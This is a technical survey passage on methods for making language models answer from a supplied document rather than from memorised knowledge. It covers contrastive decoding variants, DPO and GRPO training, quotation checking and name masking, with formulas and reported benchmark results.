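A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposes context-aware decoding, which changes the scores before they are turned into probabilities.

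At each step the model runs twice, once with the document and once with only the question and the answer so far. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) describes the two results as the model's belief after and before it sees the document. Dividing one probability by the other shows how much the document raised the chance of a token. Context-aware decoding multiplies the ordinary probability by that ratio, raised to a power a:

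new p ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)ᵃ

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the new score of each token is

(1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

When a is zero, nothing changes. Larger values favour tokens that the document made more likely.

Suppose only two answers are possible. The text's answer scores 2.0 with the document and 0.5 without it, while the remembered answer scores 2.5 with it and 3.0 without it. The document raises the score of the text's answer, but the remembered answer still scores higher, so the text's answer has a probability of about 38%. With a = 1, the text's answer gets 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the remembered answer gets 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0, which raises the probability of the text's answer to about 82%.

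The formula also shows why this method can't stop gap-filling. If the document is irrelevant to the question, the remembered answer scores about the same with and without the document. An answer that scores 3.0 both times gets a final score of 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0, so the model gives it just as readily as before.

The method helped older models a great deal against override. On passages with swapped names, LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. On news summaries, an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 4 points on the swapped passages and lost 3 on the originals.

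The main drawback of context-aware decoding is that when the document and the model's memory agree, subtracting the memory's score takes support away from the right answer. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that the method raised Llama 3 70B's score on swapped passages from 55.7% to 81.3%, but cut its score on ordinary TriviaQA questions from 90.2% to 54.6%.

Their adaptive version, AdaCAD, recalculates a for every token, setting it to a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The measure runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

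| Method | Swapped passages (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Average of six test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 77.9 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 82.5 | 62.5 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage but loses about half of the gain on false passages. Other adaptive methods use different signals. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) introduced COIECD, which identifies tokens where the sources conflict and scores them differently from the rest. *CoCoA* (2025) also considers the model's confidence with and without the document.

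A retest was much less favourable. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran context-aware decoding and these three adaptive methods on four models. Averaged over five test sets, 15 of the 16 combinations of method and model scored lower than ordinary decoding. The exception, AdaCAD with Llama 2 13B, gained 0.1 points.

Strong subtraction also affected the tokens that end an answer. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer and then kept copying from the passage, while Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander" and Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores. The retest required an exact match, so it counted Llama's long answers as wrong even when they contained the right name. That exaggerates the loss for Llama, but the faults in Qwen's and Mistral's answers would matter to users.

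Jiang and colleagues' method shifts the model's answer away from memory when the model is more confident with the document, and back towards memory when it is more confident without it. Given a false document about something they knew, models using this method gave the true answer 16% to 33% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% under ordinary decoding. Jiang and colleagues count this as progress, but if a model has been told to use only the document, it is overriding the document with memory. The method is therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants obedience, even though it had the best average scores in the paper for two of the four models.

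All these methods need the model's logits, so they can't be used with services that return only text. They also run the model a second time for every token. Editing attention heads, as Li and colleagues do with JuICE, requires access to the model's internals.

Subtracting memory can miss hidden influence because the second run receives only the question. If a user asks for the main risks in a company's report, and only the report names the company, the run without the report has no knowledge of that company to subtract. Any knowledge the name triggers in the run with the report stays in the answer.

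### Training models on documents

Developers often train assistants on a mixture of requests with and without documents. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead trained separate versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 29,000 examples, some versions with supporting passages attached and others without.

When the test questions came with passages, the versions trained with passages scored an average of 5.5 points higher across 11 test sets than those trained without them. The gain was larger on questions with altered passages, where Llama 2 rose from 54% to 75%, but Qwen lost almost 6 points on HotpotQA. The versions trained with passages did worse when the passages were removed and they had to answer from memory. General language ability hardly changed, with Llama 3.1 averaging 68.4 on seven standard tests after training with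 passages and 68.2 after training without them.

Training on false passages could cause a model to learn the false claims as facts, and another experiment examined this risk. Models trained on false facts without passages memorised them. Models trained with the passages attached absorbed less of the false information and kept more of their original knowledge.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues advise keeping two models and choosing between them based on whether a request comes with a document. The pair scored 56.7, against 55.6 for the best single model trained on a mixture. A gain of 1.1 points is small for the work of maintaining two models, though they saw a similar trend with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The routing rule is also cruder than a source restriction, because someone who attaches a report but also wants the model's own knowledge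 would get the model that is worse at supplying it.

Bi and colleagues' Context-DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. One of their passages makes the footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, a grounded response reasons its way to Komšić and a stubborn one to Charles III. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduces the loss

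−log σ(β × [log(π(g) / π₀(g)) − log(π(s) / π₀(s))])

where g is the grounded response, s the stubborn one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the grounded response gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

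After training that compared grounded responses with stubborn ones, Llama-3-8B followed the false passage on 70% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions, up from 36%, and Qwen2-7B did so on 74%, up from 24%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the grounded responses alone raised each model's rate by about 1 point, so the comparison with a stubborn response seems to matter. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions without supplying documents, changed by about 2 points at most.

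These gains carry over poorly to other kinds of passage. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compared nine ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. On ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 96%. On a different set of false statements, the share rose from 56% to 65%. DPO also lowered a small Llama model's score on ordinary HotpotQA questions by 9.5 points but left Qwen2.5-1.5B's score unchanged.

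Later work has turned to reinforcement learning, usually a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward r, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

so an answer gains only by doing better than the model's other attempts.

Most of Gupta and Gupta's GRPO variants rewarded correct answers to questions paired with accurate passages. The basic version raised Qwen's HotpotQA score by 12 points but barely changed the share of answers that followed false passages. When the passage agrees with the model's memory, the model can earn the reward by answering from either one. Even the variant that rewarded answers from false passages raised that share by less than a point. Gupta and Gupta suspected that the model gave the passage's answer too rarely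 for training to reinforce it, but GRPO still added almost nothing after they first trained the model to give that answer more often.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, had much more success with larger models and a wider range of training questions. Their method, CANOE, uses 10,000 synthetic questions. In some, the passage states the answer plainly, and in others the model has to link several facts, ignore irrelevant passages or answer according to a false passage.

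Early versions of CANOE's training rewarded only short correct answers, and the models learned to copy scraps of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. Llama-3-8B's longer answers scored 23.5 out of 100 for quality after this training, compared with 64.3 with no extra training. CANOE therefore has the model write a long answer and then a short one. It grades the long answer by giving it to the model in place of the passage and checking whether the model can still reach the right short answer.

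CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's average score on 11 tests from 57.4% to 73.6%, above GPT-4o's 65.3%. The share of the model's news summaries that MiniCheck judged to have no unsupported statements rose from 64% to 74%. Si and colleagues also found that Context-DPO lowered the same model's score on false passages in the FaithEval benchmark from 52.0% to 37.5%. Gupta and Gupta report gains from DPO on FaithEval, so that loss may depend on the details of the training.

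CANOE's reward for long answers doesn't penalize adding true facts from memory, because an answer that does so still leads to the right short answer and gets the full reward. One of the paper's examples may show this. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen model replied that the passages didn't specify. The trained model found a sitcom character shouting "Opa!" over broken plates, suggested that this might be a common Greek phrase, and added that people often use it to express joy or approval. Si and colleagues present this as an improvement, but a user who had asked for the passages alone might prefer the first reply.

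CANOE's training questions all have answers, so they don't teach a model to abstain. To teach abstention, Zhang and colleagues apply GRPO to two versions of each question, one with the key fact in the passage and one without it. A model that answers from memory regardless of the passage can't be right on both.

Training doesn't seem to remove the knowledge that causes fallback. Gupta and Gupta found that at least seven of the eight attention heads that mattered most to the choice between text and memory were the same before and after training. They also found a direction in the original model's internal state that favoured the text. Subtracting it from the trained models undid most of DPO's gain, and adding it to the original model produced 35% of that gain. Training had apparently strengthened the model's existing preference for the text. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion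 parameters, and nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can check whether the same is true of those.

### Requiring quotations and blocking answers

A company that can't retrain a model can still control what reaches the user. It can have the model copy the relevant sentences before answering, then use software to check that each quotation appears word for word in the document. Models are good at this kind of copying. In *Task Matters*, even small models could copy the right sentence from a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training. If the model finds nothing to quote, the software can reply that the text gives no answer, which prevents the most obvious cases of the model filling gaps in the text from its training.

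A model can quote the text accurately and still give an answer the quotation doesn't support. With Belarus deleted from the list of Ukraine's neighbours, for example, it could quote the list and then answer "Ukraine". Quotations also don't work well for some questions. If a tenant asks whether a lease mentions pets and it doesn't, the model has no sentence to quote.

A stricter version passes only the quotations to a second run of the model, which writes the answer. This keeps irrelevant text out, but it can lose context. If the quoted sentence says the landlord acted in bad faith, and the sentence before it attributes that claim to the tenant's lawyer, the answer may present an accusation as fact.

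Developers can also train models to quote the source. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to retrieve evidence from the document as part of its reasoning. *GenProve* (2026) rewards a model for tagging each sentence of its answer with the source sentence it draws on and labelling the link as quotation, compression or inference. A lawyer could then accept the quotations and compressions and check only the inferences.

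Another design runs a support checker on every answer and blocks those that fail. Suppose, as before, that the checker catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, it blocks 40 bad answers and 95 good ones. Of the 865 that get through, 10 are bad, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%.

The checker would do worse if the unsupported claims were true facts from the model's memory. FaithJudge flagged only about 40% of the summaries whose worst fault was such an addition. At that rate, the checker would miss 30 of the 50 bad answers and the error rate would still be 3.4%. Withholding low-confidence answers doesn't solve this either, because models are most confident about famous facts.

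### Removing the cues that trigger memory

Quotation rules, support checkers and rewards for grounded answers would all allow a list of risks as long as every item appears in the report, even if the model chose those items because it remembers which ones came true. *GRACE* trains a small model to label each step of the reasoning as faithful to the text or not, and uses those labels as a reward. This could discourage a model from writing down outside facts as it reasons. But in the forecasting tests, models kept an advantage on events they had read about in training even when their written reasoning contained no forbidden facts, so removing those facts from the reasoning may not reduce their influence on the answer.

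Masking replaces names and other identifying details before the model sees the document. The software keeps a list of the replacements and restores the real names in the answer. This seems to have helped with short texts in Glasserman and Lin's trading simulation, where returns were higher when they masked the company names in headlines.

Longer documents are much harder to disguise, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found when GPT-4o recognised companies from masked earnings calls. A user can test the masking by asking the model to guess the company. A correct guess shows that the masking has failed, though a wrong one doesn't prove that it has worked.

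Partial masking might even do harm. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiment, models made the most mistakes when about half of a text's details were invented. Those texts used realistic false names, so neutral labels such as "Company A" may be safer. Masking also removes information that some tasks need. If "State B" replaces "Delaware" in a contract's governing-law clause, a lawyer can't ask about the clause's effect.

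The most thorough remedy would be a model that never stored the facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues propose models that keep many facts in an external database, which a developer could in principle disconnect when a user restricts the model to a document. The model would still have general knowledge in its parameters, such as how financial crises usually unfold, and this could influence the risks it identifies.
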